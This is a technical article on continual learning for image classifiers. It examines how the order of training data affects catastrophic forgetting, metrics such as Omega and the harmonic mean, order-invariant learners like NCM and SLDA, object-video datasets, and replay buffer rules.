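Cutting a shuffled stream into ten equal parts and comparing each class's best accuracy with its last would make the forgetting score depend on arbitrary cuts. Ordinary fluctuations would also usually make the best of the ten accuracies higher than the last, even if the learner had forgotten nothing. Instance order is an awkward intermediate case, because a class can return with a new object after the experimenter has recorded that class as finished.

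Learners can forget in a shuffled stream, as Lee and Storkey's experiments with unchanging data showed. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) points out that retention measures detect only forgetting between tasks, so a shuffled stream needs a different measure. Pairwise interference, which is how much an update on one example changes the error on another, can be computed at every step within a single task.

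Hayes and Kanan avoid the problem by running the same learner on both orders and comparing final accuracies, which exist for any stream. They combine the iid accuracy $a$ and the class-iid accuracy $c$ in a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of two numbers, so a learner has to do well on both orders to score well. On Places-365, the fine-tuning baseline scored 44.0% on the shuffled stream and 2.9% on the class-ordered one. Its ordinary average is 23.5%, which would put it ahead of streaming one-vs-rest, which scored 20.0% on both. Its harmonic mean is only 5.4%, which puts it far behind streaming one-vs-rest.

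In a related setting, *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2024) objects to using the harmonic mean to combine accuracy on the original classes with accuracy on new ones, because the result no longer has a clear meaning and is zero whenever either accuracy is zero. The first objection applies here too, since 5.4% is not the baseline's accuracy on any stream. The harmonic mean also does not measure forgetting. Naive Bayes scored 12.7% on both orders, but a learner that scored 44.0% on one and 7.4% on the other would have the same mean. Reporting the two accuracies separately is more informative than reporting their mean.

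### Omega: accuracy relative to an offline model

Fifty per cent accuracy may be poor for ten kitchen objects and good for 200 species of bird. Omega corrects for this by dividing the learner's accuracy at each test by that of an offline baseline and averaging the ratios. In the version that Hayes and colleagues used in their 2018 workshop paper,

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{A_1}{A_1^{\text{off}}} + \dots + \frac{A_m}{A_m^{\text{off}}}\right).$$

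Here $A_i$ is the learner's accuracy at the $i$-th of $m$ tests, and $A_i^{\text{off}}$ is the accuracy of a model trained conventionally on all the data up to that point. A value of 1 means that the learner keeps pace with offline training.

Suppose the offline model in the example scores 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88 on the classes seen so far. The ratios are then 1.00, 0.737, 0.778 and 0.625, and their average, Omega, is 0.785. Omega is higher than the last ratio because it includes the easy early tests.

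In the original version of Omega, Kemker and colleagues divided every accuracy by the same number, the offline network's accuracy on the classes of the first session, and started the sum at the second session. With a divisor of 0.88, the example gives an Omega of 0.739.

The choice of test set can matter much more, or not at all, depending on how the offline model was trained. If the offline model has also been trained only on the classes seen so far, switching to the full test set multiplies both accuracies by the same $i/n$, and Omega stays at 0.785. If the offline model has been trained on all four classes from the start and scores 0.88 throughout, the full test set gives an Omega of 0.476.

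The ratio is unreliable when the baseline is weak. *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) reports high values of Omega on photographs of house numbers for networks whose offline accuracy was at chance level, so a small fluctuation was enough to beat the baseline. By 2022 Hayes and Kanan had switched to final accuracy and were using Ω for NetScore, a different score that also includes memory and running time.

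### How low can a seen-classes score go?

A learner that has forgotten everything still gets a respectable average on a class-ordered stream. The following floor is a calculation from the definitions and does not come from the papers. Suppose a learner always names the latest class. After $k$ classes with equally many test images, it is right on one image in $k$. Over a stream of $n$ classes, its average accuracy on the classes seen so far is

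$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k},$$

which is 0.293 for ten classes. A learner that guesses at random among the classes it has met has the same average, so a score at the floor does not show whether a learner forgot or never learned. In the four-class example the floor is 0.521, which makes the first learner's average of 0.738 less impressive.

Dividing by the offline score raises Omega's floor. In the replay paper by Hayes and colleagues, the offline network reaches 79.47% on iCubWorld 1.0 with all ten classes. It should do better with fewer classes, so the divisor lies between 0.79 and 1, which puts the floor between 0.293 and 0.369. On CORe50, where the offline network reaches 81.66%, the upper end of the floor's range is 0.359.

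All the reported scores for unprotected networks on ten-class, class-ordered streams of these images fall inside those ranges:

| Dataset and order | Source | Omega of the unprotected network | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCubWorld 1.0, ordered by class | Workshop paper | 0.308 | 0.293–0.369 |
| iCubWorld 1.0, class-iid | Replay paper | 0.312 | 0.293–0.369 |
| iCubWorld 1.0, class-instance | Replay paper | 0.320 | 0.293–0.369 |
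| CORe50, class-iid | Replay paper | 0.324 | 0.293–0.359 |
| CORe50, class-instance | Replay paper | 0.327 | 0.293–0.359 |

A network that retained only the latest class would score an Omega of 0.31, so this score does not necessarily mean that a network has kept a third of what an offline model learned.

The comparison assumes that the tests covered only the classes seen so far, or that the offline model was limited to those classes too. The workshop paper states the first for its class-ordered stream. The replay paper refers to "all test data", which is ambiguous, but its other results show that the offline model faced the same limit as the learner. A learner that has seen $k$ of ten classes can get at most $k/10$ of the full test set right, or 0.55 on average. Against a fixed offline score of 0.7947, its Omega could not exceed 0.69, but replay with every past example stored scored 1.004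 on the class-iid stream of iCubWorld.

Kemker and colleagues provide a cleaner check with an MNIST stream that began with five digits together and added the other five one at a time. A learner that always predicts the latest digit would average 0.129 over those five additions, and dividing by a nearly perfect offline score hardly changes this. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights most important for earlier data, scored 0.133. It had perfect accuracy on each new digit just after learning it but kept only 0.1% of the offline accuracy on the first five.

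Unprotected networks score even lower on instance-ordered streams, with 0.255 on iCubWorld in the workshop paper, 0.206 on iCubWorld in the replay paper, and 0.162 on CORe50. The floor, which is the score of a learner that always names the latest class, is also lower on these streams, so the lower scores alone don't show that instance order causes more forgetting than class order. In a random sequence of iCubWorld's thirty training videos, nearly nine of the ten classes have appeared by the halfway point, compared with five in a class-ordered stream, so this learner is tested on nearly the full set of classes for more of the stream.

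Averaged over random sequences of those videos, its accuracy on the classes seen so far is about 0.18. The workshop paper tested instance order on the full test set, but this makes no difference if the offline model has trained only on the data up to the time of each test. Dividing by the offline model's accuracy on those classes raises 0.18 to 0.23 if that accuracy is 0.79. The result is higher still if the offline model is less accurate early on, when it has seen only one object of most classes. CORe50 has more videos, so the first few tests count for less and the floor before division lies between 0.10 and 0.18.

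So the networks on instance-ordered streams also score at or near their floor. The drop from about 0.32 to about 0.2 mostly reflects how quickly new classes arrive, and is poor evidence that videos of single objects make a network forget more.

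## What does the gap between shuffled and class-ordered streams reveal?

A learner's accuracy on a stream depends on the order of the images, but also on the images themselves, the features, the number of updates and the test set. Comparing the same learner on the iid and class-iid streams controls for most of these other factors. Both streams contain the same images, a frozen backbone gives each image the same features in both, and the learner takes the same final test after the same number of examples, so a large difference in final accuracy must come from the order. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes a stream's order from its "scope", the range of experience it covers, and reordering leaves the scope unchanged. The same paper notes that researchers rarely comment on the order of a whole stream and usually just average over several random seeds.

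The shuffled run also rules out some explanations for a low score on the class-ordered run. If a learner does well after one shuffled pass, its features were good enough and one pass was long enough. Two explanations remain, and the gap covers both: the learner may have forgotten the old classes, or it may never have learned to separate classes that it never saw together. A classifier that sees only mugs for an hour can get every example right by answering "mug", without learning what distinguishes a mug from a hat.

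### A perceptron that loses a class

The online perceptron is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the backbone produces only two features per image. Class A has one image, (1, 0), and class B has two, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.1). Class A comes first in the stream.

The first image of each class sets that class's weights, so $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0.8, 0.6)$. At this point the perceptron still recognises A's image, which scores 1 for A and 0.8 for B. Then B's second image arrives. It scores 0.9 for A and $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.78$ for B, so the perceptron wrongly answers A. It adds the image to B's weights and subtracts it from A's:

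$$w_B = (1.7,\ 0.7), \qquad w_A = (0.1,\ -0.1).$$

A's image now scores 0.1 for A and 1.7 for B, so the perceptron misclassifies it as B. A single mistake on a B image caused this change. The perceptron now classifies both B images correctly, so more images like them would not change its weights, and in a class-ordered stream no A image will follow to correct the error.

In a shuffled stream, another image of A soon arrives. If it has the same features (1, 0), the perceptron misclassifies it and updates its weights to $w_A = (1.1, -0.1)$ and $w_B = (0.7, 0.7)$. A's image is now classified correctly, scoring 1.1 for A and 0.7 for B, but B's second image is wrong again, scoring 0.98 for A and 0.70 for B. If images like these two keep alternating, the weights settle after ten corrections on B's second image and nine on A's (counting ties as mistakes). The final weights, $w_A = (1, -1)$ and $w_B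 = (0.8, 1.6)$, classify all three images correctly. The perceptron can't reach them in the class-ordered stream because no more images of A arrive once B's begin.

### The results on Places

Hayes and Kanan ran this comparison in 2022 on Places-365 and its smaller, long-tailed version, Places-LT. Places-365 has between 3,068 and 5,000 training images per class, over 1.8 million in all. Places-LT has 62,500, with as few as 5 and as many as 4,980 per class. Both use the same test set of 100 images per class. The study combined each learner with five frozen backbones (two sizes of MobileNet-v3, two of EfficientNet, and ResNet-18). On Places-365 it ran each combination once per order. On Places-LT it averaged over three permutations. These are the final accuracies in per cent, averaged over the backbones:

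| Learner | Places-365, iid | Places-365, class-iid | Places-LT, iid | Places-LT, class-iid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 44.0 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 5.0 |
| Perceptron | 32.2 | 0.9 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| Replay, 2 per class | 43.4 | 20.7 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Replay, 20 per class | 44.1 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 29.2 |
| SLDA | 39.3 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| NCM | 33.9 | 33.9 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Streaming one-vs-rest | 20.0 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
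| Naive Bayes | 12.7 | 12.7 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

On Places-365, the fine-tuning baseline is almost the best learner when the images are shuffled and almost the worst when they are sorted by class. Its class-ordered score averages 2.9% across five backbones, compared with 0.27% for random guessing among the 365 classes. It scored about 6% with the two EfficientNets and below 1% with the other three backbones. One possible reason is that the EfficientNet features of different classes overlap less, so each gradient step harms old classes less, but Hayes and Kanan did not measure the overlap.

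Each order was run only once on Places-365, so the results don't show how much a different sequence of classes would change the scores. But the gaps are large and similar across backbones, at 39.6 to 44.4 points for fine-tuning and 10.5 to 13.1 points for replay with 20 images per class. Chance variation in the class sequence could not plausibly explain the fine-tuning gaps.

Replay and fine-tuning use the same gradient step, so they are useful to compare. On shuffled Places-365, replay scores 44.1% and fine-tuning 44.0%, although each replay update uses 51 images instead of one. The extra training doesn't help there, so replay's 29.4-point lead on the class-ordered stream must come from protection against the ordering, which a buffer of at most 7,300 images, about 0.4% of the stream, provides. On Places-LT, replay leads by 11 points even when the data are shuffled. Its buffer holds roughly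 equal numbers of each class, which probably offsets the stream's imbalance, so replay's advantage on this dataset has more than one cause.

The two learners without protection did better on class-ordered Places-LT than on class-ordered Places-365, even though Places-LT has about one twenty-ninth as many images. Shorter blocks mean fewer updates that damage earlier classes. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times higher on Places-LT, so its improvement may not come only from the shorter blocks. But the perceptron has no learning rate, and its score still rose from 0.9% to 4.1%.

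A small gap, like a low forgetting score, can mean that the learner had low accuracy to begin with. Fine-tuning's gap shrinks from 41.1 points on Places-365 to 15.4 on Places-LT, mostly because its accuracy on the shuffled stream falls by more than half. The gap also doesn't show which learner to use. Replay with 20 images per class scores 4.8 points higher than SLDA on shuffled Places-365 but 7.0 points lower on the class-ordered stream, so the choice depends on the order in which the device will receive data.

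### Why nearest class mean has no gap

Four of the learners score the same under both orders, and for NCM this is a theorem. Suppose that after $c$ examples of a class, the stored average is $\mu = \frac{1}{c}(z_1 + \dots + z_c)$. This holds after one example. When the next one arrives, the update gives

$$\frac{c\,\mu + z_{c+1}}{c+1} = \frac{z_1 + \dots + z_c + z_{c+1}}{c+1},$$

so it holds after every example. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and examples of other classes never enter it. Any reordering of the same data therefore produces the same averages, and NCM makes the same predictions from them, apart from rounding errors in the computer.

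The proof applies only to frozen features and only to the state at the end of the stream. Halfway through, NCM has seen half the classes if the stream is class-ordered and nearly all of them if it is shuffled.

Streaming one-vs-rest computes its predictions from the same averages and counts, so the proof applies to it directly. Naive Bayes also uses a variance for each feature and class, which depends only on the sum of the values and the sum of their squares.

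The same argument covers a much stronger classifier, ridge regression, which fits a linear map from features to labels and penalises large weights. If $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the solution is

$$W = (R + \lambda I)^{-1} C, \qquad R = \sum z z^{\top}, \qquad C = \sum z y^{\top}.$$

Both $R$ and $C$ are plain sums over the examples. *SPARCL* (2026) builds on this form, and *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) proves that the accumulated sums give exactly the same weights as joint training on all the data. The proof requires frozen features and targets that all refer to the same starting weights.

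*FlyPrompt* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such sums only in its router, which sends each image to one of several expert modules. The experts learn by gradient descent and remain sensitive to order. The router isn't invariant to every reordering either, because its target for each image is the task in which the image arrived, so moving an image to another task changes its target.

An order-invariant learner can still lose accuracy on old classes when new ones arrive. When cups arrive, NCM may start to mistake some mugs for cups, but it would have ended up making the same mistakes if the cups had come first. In ridge regression the classes interact more strongly because, as *SPARCL* points out, they all share one inverse matrix. A new class changes that matrix and therefore the weights of every old class.

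### Is SLDA exactly order-invariant?

SLDA stores the same averages as NCM, so any dependence on order must come from its shared covariance matrix. Multiplying the update in Hayes and Kanan's 2019 paper by $t+1$ gives

$$(t+1)\,\Sigma_{\text{new}} = t\,\Sigma + \frac{t}{t+1}\,(z-\mu_y)(z-\mu_y)^{\top}.$$

Each example adds its squared deviation from the class average, weighted by $t/(t+1)$, where $t$ counts all the examples so far. The exact formula for a running sum of squared deviations uses the weight $c_y/(c_y+1)$, where $c_y$ counts only the earlier examples of the same class. Using $t$ instead of $c_y$ makes the sum depend on the order of the examples, which it otherwise would not.

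Suppose there is one feature and two classes, each class has the value 0 followed by 2, and the first example of a class only sets its average. In the order A, A, B, B, the second examples add $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4$ and $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 4$, and dividing the sum by four gives a variance of 1.25. In the order A, B, A, B, they add $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 4$ and $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 4$, which gives 1.42. The exact variance is 1 in both cases.

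So SLDA is not quite order-invariant, and Hayes and Kanan acknowledged that the matrix "is sensitive to class ordering". With thousands of images per class, almost all the weights are close to 1 under either formula, so the difference is very small. In the Places experiments, SLDA's iid and class-iid scores agree to the first decimal place in nine of ten cases. The exception is the larger MobileNet on Places-LT, with 31.8% for iid order and 31.9% for class-iid.

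Jučas and Pan store plain sums, which give exactly the same classifier as joint training. Hajizada and colleagues update the inverse matrix directly after each example, also without approximation.

### Zero gap, poor classifier

A classifier that gives the same answer for every image also has no gap. Naive Bayes with the ResNet-18 backbone comes close to this, scoring 0.3% on Places-365 under both orders, about the same as guessing. Hayes and Kanan attribute its poor results to its independence assumption, which shuffling can't fix.

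In the three-image example, NCM also makes a mistake that no order can correct. The average of B's two images is (0.85, 0.35). B's second image, at (0.9, 0.1), is about 0.25 from that average but only 0.14 from A's, so NCM always labels it A. The perceptron eventually gets all three images right if they keep returning. This kind of limitation hurts NCM a lot on Places-365, where it gets 33.9%, ten points below what fine-tuning gets from the same features in a shuffled stream.

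Order-invariant learners are more useful as controls. If NCM's final accuracy differs between two orders, something other than the order has changed, such as the features or the test set, or some images are missing.

The gap can also come from the scoring. In a CORe50 experiment from their 2019 paper, Hayes and Kanan ran SLDA on an ImageNet backbone with a fixed covariance matrix. This learner ends with the same classifier whatever the order, but its Omega, the average ratio of its accuracy to an offline model's, was 0.868 on the shuffled stream and 0.926 on the class-ordered one. The class-ordered score was probably higher because that stream's early tests are easy.

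In that paper's main experiment, the experimenters also fine-tuned the backbone and computed a starting covariance matrix before each run, on 1,200 images chosen to match the order. The images came from all ten classes for the shuffled stream but only two for the class-ordered one. Nearly all of SLDA's apparent sensitivity to order came from computing the matrix on two classes. With a fixed matrix, SLDA scored 0.967 on the shuffled stream and 0.916 on the class-ordered stream. When the experimenters kept the fine-tuned backbone but started from a matrix of ones, the scores were 0.963 and 0.967.

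NCM is a baseline that more elaborate learners should be able to beat. On both class-ordered Places streams, however, replay with 20 images per class scores 1.6 points below NCM, and only SLDA scores above it.

### How far has the gap closed?

By 2026, what the gap revealed depended mainly on whether the network's features changed during the stream. The gap persists when they do. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) provides the clearest measurement, running the same replay method on class-incremental and shuffled streams. On CIFAR-100, the method's accuracy was 28.2% on the class-incremental stream and 35.3% on the shuffled one. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it was 21.2% and 26.5%. The best methods in the comparison reached 30.4% on class-incremental CIFAR-100 and 23.6% on class-incremental Tiny ImageNet. These class-incremental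 streams were easier than class-iid order because each task mixed five or ten classes.

The study then froze the trained networks and fitted a new linear classifier to each on all the training data. On CIFAR-100, the network trained on the class-incremental stream now scored 44.9%, and the one trained on the shuffled stream scored 45.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the class-incremental network scored slightly higher, at 35.6% against 34.3%. Class ordering had barely harmed the features, so most of the gap came from the original classifiers.

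*One Adapter, One Pass* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pretrained networks that learn through an adapter, a small added module. Much of their forgetting occurs because the features drift and the old classifier no longer fits them. Once this drift was corrected, the paper's single adapter outperformed methods that use several.

Absolute accuracies remain low for networks that learn from the stream itself. Shanbhag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in one pass through class-incremental streams with somewhat blurred task boundaries. With 2,000 stored images, the best replay methods reached 54.9% on CIFAR-10, 25.2% on CIFAR-100 and 16.0% on Tiny ImageNet. With 200, the best results were 42.3%, 14.9% and 6.6%. The paper has no shuffled run, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the shortfall comes from the order. They also can't be compared directly with the 2023 results,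 which came from a different network and training procedure.

Hayes, Kafle and colleagues compromised in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) by freezing only the early layers and training the later ones with replay of compressed features. REMIND's Omega on CORe50 was 0.985 for iid order and 0.978 for class-iid order. But compression allowed it to store 4,465 of the 6,000 training images for replay, nearly three quarters of the stream.

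The same paper reports a reversed gap on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes. REMIND scored 0.720 when the questions were shuffled and 0.985 when they were grouped by type. The paper suggests that the grouping may have worked like a curriculum, but the two runs also started from different initial training data, which may have contributed. Hayes and Kanan's 2022 description of shuffled and sorted data as the best and worst cases is therefore a reasonable expectation, but it does not always hold. *Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning* (2026) shows that the gap between naive online learning and offline training can grow explosively under some orders. It also proves a bound for a method that corrects the training targets during training.

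Order-invariant classifiers trained on frozen pretrained features have no gap between shuffled and class-ordered streams, because they produce the same result in any order. Recent work has concentrated on making them as accurate as joint training, which is a harder standard than one shuffled pass because joint training can go through the data repeatedly. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) tested linear discriminant analysis on features from a pretrained language model. On four text datasets it scored between 86.4% and 93.7%, which was 1.4 to 2.3 points below joint training. Its standard deviation was 0.00 on all four, as one would expect if the runs differed only in their order. An ensemble of classifiers that first apply a nonlinear (kernel) transformation to the features was as accurate as joint training.

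*Online incremental learning for audio classification using a pretrained audio model* (2025) reports a final accuracy 1.9 points above that of joint training after a single pass over the data, which shows that one pass can be enough. However, joint training was not a true upper bound, because the joint model was a plain linear classifier, while the online method first passed the features through a fixed random projection and a nonlinear function.

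Such classifiers also perform almost as well after one training pass as after several. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) found that its closed-form classifier lost very little when limited to one pass, and still led the best competing method by 4.99 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. *LibContinual* (2025) found that methods with a frozen pretrained backbone did far better in one pass than methods trained from scratch. The pretrained methods scored so similarly on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet that these benchmarks were barely useful for comparing them.

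## What does a stream of object videos test?

Comparing shuffled and class-ordered photographs shows what happens when classes stop returning, but testing how a learner copes with two hundred nearly identical images in a row requires video. Instance order shuffles whole videos of single objects. The near-duplicate frames within a video push the network towards one answer, and the return of each class in later videos repairs some of the damage. Class-instance order keeps the runs of similar frames but removes this repair, because classes don't return.

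A small calculation shows how strongly consecutive frames of one object bias a classifier toward that object's class. Suppose a one-layer classifier without protection against forgetting labels each frame "mug" or "hat". Its weights start at zero, all feature vectors have length one, and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first frame of a mug video, the gradient step raises the score of "mug" by 0.5 relative to "hat". If the next frames are identical, this lead grows by 0.38 and then 0.29, with smaller steps because the classifier already assigns "mug" a higher probability. The lead reaches 2.7 after 15 frames and 5.3 after 200.

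All these steps point in the same direction. A hat image whose features overlap with the mug's by one half shifts towards "mug" half as much as the mug image does, or about 2.6 after 200 frames. With a learning rate of 0.001, however, 200 frames produce a lead of only 0.19. At that rate no single video changes much, and the effects of many videos average out if the classes keep returning. An instance-ordered stream can therefore be almost as easy as a shuffled one or very hard, depending on how the learner trains.

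### Three collections of object videos

Most of these experiments use one of three datasets, which differ in how often a class can reappear in the stream and in what the test images show.

| Dataset | Classes | Objects | Training videos | Frames per video | Objects in the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCubWorld 1.0 | 10 | 40, of which 30 for training | 30 | About 200 | Probably one new object per class |
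| CORe50 | 10 | 50 | 400 | About 300, often thinned to 15 | The training objects in new settings |
| OpenLORIS | 40 | 121 | Up to 4,356 | About 110 | Apparently the training objects |

iCubWorld 1.0 contains groceries such as bananas, bottles and yogurts. Fanello, Ciliberto and colleagues (2013), in *iCub World*, describe how a person held each item in front of a humanoid robot and named it aloud while the robot's camera followed its movement. The training set has three objects per class, and the iCubWorld project's website lists several test sets, including one with a different person holding a known object and one with a new object from each class. Hayes and colleagues' 2018 replay paper doesn't name the test set it used. But it counts four objects per class with about 200 images each, 600 for training and 200 for testing, which fits a test on the fourth object.

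*CORe50* (Lomonaco and Maltoni, 2017) introduced a larger dataset, with 164,866 images of 50 household objects (*CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition*, 2020). It includes a video of each object in each of 11 sessions, which differ in lighting, background and pose. The standard split reserves sessions 3, 7 and 10 for testing (*Learning Novel Objects Continually Through Curiosity*, 2021), which leaves 400 training videos. Hayes and co-workers keep one frame per second, giving 15 frames per video and 6,000 in all. iCubWorld has almost the same number of training frames but only 30 videos, so its runs of consecutive frames from one video are 13 times as long.

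"Instance" has a looser meaning on CORe50 than in the usual definition of instance order. Hayes and colleagues' REMIND paper divides the stream into portions of 1,200 images, each from "80 unique object instances". The dataset has only 50 objects, so an instance here must be a single video, and 80 videos of 15 frames make 1,200 images. *Few-Shot Continual Active Learning by a Robot* (2022) likewise counts 400 training "object instances". The same mug can therefore return in up to seven other settings, which should reverse more forgetting than the return of a different mug.

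Hayes and Kanan report over 440,000 training images and over 53,000 test images for OpenLORIS. Their full instance stream includes training videos of every object, so the test apparently contains no unfamiliar objects. They don't say in their description of the dataset whether the test images come from separate recording sessions. If they came from the same sessions as the training images, the test would be even easier.

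High accuracy on CORe50 therefore shows that a learner can recognise familiar objects in new surroundings, and high accuracy on OpenLORIS probably shows no more than that. Neither shows that it can recognise a mug it has never seen. iCubWorld's test on new objects does address this, but its roughly 2,000 frames show only ten objects, one per class, so a single unusual object can noticeably change the result.

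Recognizing a known object in new surroundings can be as hard as recognizing a new object. Fanello and colleagues tested four recognition methods that predate deep features. One of them, sparse coding, was 89.8% accurate on new images of the training objects held by the same person. Its accuracy fell to 44.0% on new objects, to 38.2% on known objects held by someone else, and to 19.2% when the robot held the object.

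This was partly because the classifiers had learned the background. Fanello and colleagues took ten images per class on which accuracy was 99% and separated the object from its surroundings. Accuracy was 80% with only the object and 68% with only the background. A long run of video frames shows the same hand and wall with the object, so a learner can easily associate all of them with the label. CORe50 penalises this shortcut because its test sessions have different backgrounds.

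### Why did fine-tuning fail on iCubWorld and succeed on OpenLORIS?

Two results for instance order seem to contradict each other. In the 2018 replay paper, a network with no protection against forgetting had an Omega of only 0.206 on iCubWorld and 0.162 on CORe50. In 2022, Hayes and Kanan's fine-tuning baseline reached a final accuracy of 89.8% on OpenLORIS.

Experiments on CORe50 between these two papers help to explain the difference. The table gives the Omega of unprotected networks under all four orders.

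| Dataset and year | Part of the network that learned | iid | class-iid | instance | class-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCubWorld, 2018 | New classifier with three hidden layers | 0.616 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.320 |
| CORe50, 2018 | New classifier with three hidden layers | 0.808 | 0.324 | 0.162 | 0.327 |
| CORe50, 2019 | Output layer | 0.975 | 0.340 | 0.916 | 0.341 |
| CORe50, 2020 | Last three layers | 0.961 | 0.334 | 0.851 | 0.334 |
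| CORe50, 2019 | Whole network | 0.923 | 0.334 | 0.287 | 0.334 |

The metric can't be the main explanation. The same metric on the same dataset gives scores from 0.162 to 0.916 under instance order.

The number of videos is a more plausible explanation for iCubWorld, where each class has three training videos and so can return only twice. OpenLORIS averages 109 videos per class, including any used for testing. These were probably scattered through the stream. If all the videos of an object had stayed together, classes with a single object would never have returned, and fine-tuning would probably have forgotten them. But CORe50 has 40 training videos per class, and the 2018 network did even worse there than on iCubWorld, so more returns may help but aren't enough.

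The best-supported explanation is how much of the network is updated during the stream. Hayes and Kanan (2019) ran fine-tuning on CORe50 twice from the same starting network. Under instance order, updating only the output layer gave an Omega of 0.916, while updating the whole network gave 0.287. The shuffled scores were 0.975 and 0.923, so the whole network could learn the images in one pass, but not when they arrived as videos. Hayes and Kanan attribute the good results on shuffled and instance-ordered streams to classes reappearing later in the stream. Classes reappeared just as often when the whole network was updated, so this explanation holds only when the output layer alone is updated.

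The opposite happens in ordinary training. When Wolfe and Kyrillidis fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy fell steadily as they froze more of its parameters. Freezing limits what a network can learn, but when the network trains on a video stream without protection against forgetting, it also keeps the latest video from overwriting as much of what the network learned earlier.

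The studies also had different starting points. The 2018 classifiers started from scratch, while the 2019 and 2020 runs began with offline training on 1,200 images. These images came, in instance order, from 80 videos, which would almost always include every class. Yet the whole network still did poorly after this training, and fine-tuning did well on OpenLORIS without any offline training on that dataset.

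The role of the learning rate is harder to judge. The 2018 paper used 0.0001 for iCubWorld and 0.002 for CORe50, values chosen for offline training in batches of 256. Hayes and Kanan's 2022 study tried four rates for its online learners and used the best one for OpenLORIS, 0.001. The network with the lowest rate did badly, so overly large steps cannot explain its result. It may have learned too slowly, since it reached only 0.616 on the shuffled stream.

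The 2018 classifiers also used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over recent inputs. These averages are unrepresentative when a run of frames shows only one object. This may have contributed to the collapse, but the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the other differences.

Fine-tuning's 89.8% on OpenLORIS is an average over five backbones, from 82.1% with ResNet-18 to 96.3% with EfficientNet-B1. On the same stream, NCM scored 80.8%, replay with 20 images per class 95.2% and SLDA 97.3%. Fine-tuning beat NCM, which order cannot affect, probably because NCM's class averages are too crude for these objects. This result doesn't show that fine-tuning resists forgetting in general, and without a shuffled run on OpenLORIS, we can't tell how much the video order reduced accuracy.

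### What changes when classes no longer return?

When only the output layer is fine-tuned on CORe50, Omega falls by 0.06 if the stream shuffles whole videos instead of individual frames, and by another 0.58 if the videos are also grouped by class. Within a stream grouped by class, keeping each video's frames in time order makes almost no difference. Omega is 0.340 when the frames of each class are shuffled (class-iid order) and 0.341 when its videos are kept intact (class-instance order).

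The average accuracies in the REMIND paper show how complete the forgetting is. When only the last three layers learned, average accuracy over the full test set was 76.27% for instance order and 11.95% for both class orders. A network that knew two of the ten classes at the first test and only the latest class at each of the next four would average

$$\frac{20 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10}{5} = 12\%.$$

The network thus apparently kept nothing but the latest class, so runs of near-duplicates could do no further damage.

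Elastic weight consolidation hardly helped in Hayes and Kanan's 2019 experiments, scoring 0.413 under both class-iid and class-instance order. When they supplied the task label at test time, leaving only two possible answers, it scored 0.893 and 0.903, respectively.

Small differences between the columns may come from the scoring, which seems to give the class orders results about 0.06 higher. The order-invariant SLDA control, with an ImageNet backbone and a fixed covariance matrix, scored 0.861 for instance order and 0.927 for class-instance order, and the gap between its iid and class-iid scores was similar. Removing the returns to earlier classes therefore lowers performance slightly more than the raw difference suggests.

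Some methods can't be tested on every ordering. iCaRL, a well-known replay method, assumes that a class in one batch never appears in another. The REMIND paper therefore reports results for iCaRL and two of its successors only on the two class orders. A benchmark that includes only class-ordered streams would not reveal this limitation.

### Which frames should a small memory keep?

Replay restores old classes to the training mixture, so its success depends on what it has stored. Hayes and colleagues compared several storage rules in 2018, giving each class its own buffer with room for between 2 and 256 examples. After every new example, the network trained on the whole buffer. Their own rule, ExStream, merges similar examples to make room. When a buffer is full, it finds the two closest stored points, $w_i$ and $w_j$, which represent $c_i$ and $c_j$ examples, and replaces them with their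 weighted average:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{c_i w_i + c_j w_j}{c_i + c_j}.$$

The new example then takes the free place.

Suppose each image has one feature and the buffer holds three examples. The first object gives the values 0 and 1, and the second gives 10, 11 and 12. A first-in, first-out queue ends with 10, 11 and 12, so it has lost the first object. ExStream merges 0 with 1 and then 10 with 11, so it ends with 0.5, 10.5 and 12. Online k-means, another rule in the comparison, merges each new example into the closest stored point and ends with 0, 1 and 11. ExStream keeps points from both objects and stores the newest frame unchanged.

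The table gives Omega averaged over all buffer sizes, with iCubWorld before the stroke and CORe50 after it.

| Storage rule | iid | class-iid | instance | class-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0.960 / 0.959 | 0.866 / 0.760 | 0.810 / 0.911 | 0.733 / 0.677 |
| Reservoir sampling (random replacement) | 0.902 / 0.857 | 0.898 / 0.809 | 0.932 / 0.891 | 0.902 / 0.799 |
| Online k-means | 0.914 / 0.893 | 0.955 / 0.927 | 0.967 / 0.903 | 0.915 / 0.892 |
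| ExStream | 0.953 / 0.951 | 0.953 / 0.868 | 0.989 / 0.950 | 0.969 / 0.882 |
| Store everything | 0.977 / 0.984 | 1.004 / 1.001 | 1.006 / 1.033 | 1.001 / 1.011 |

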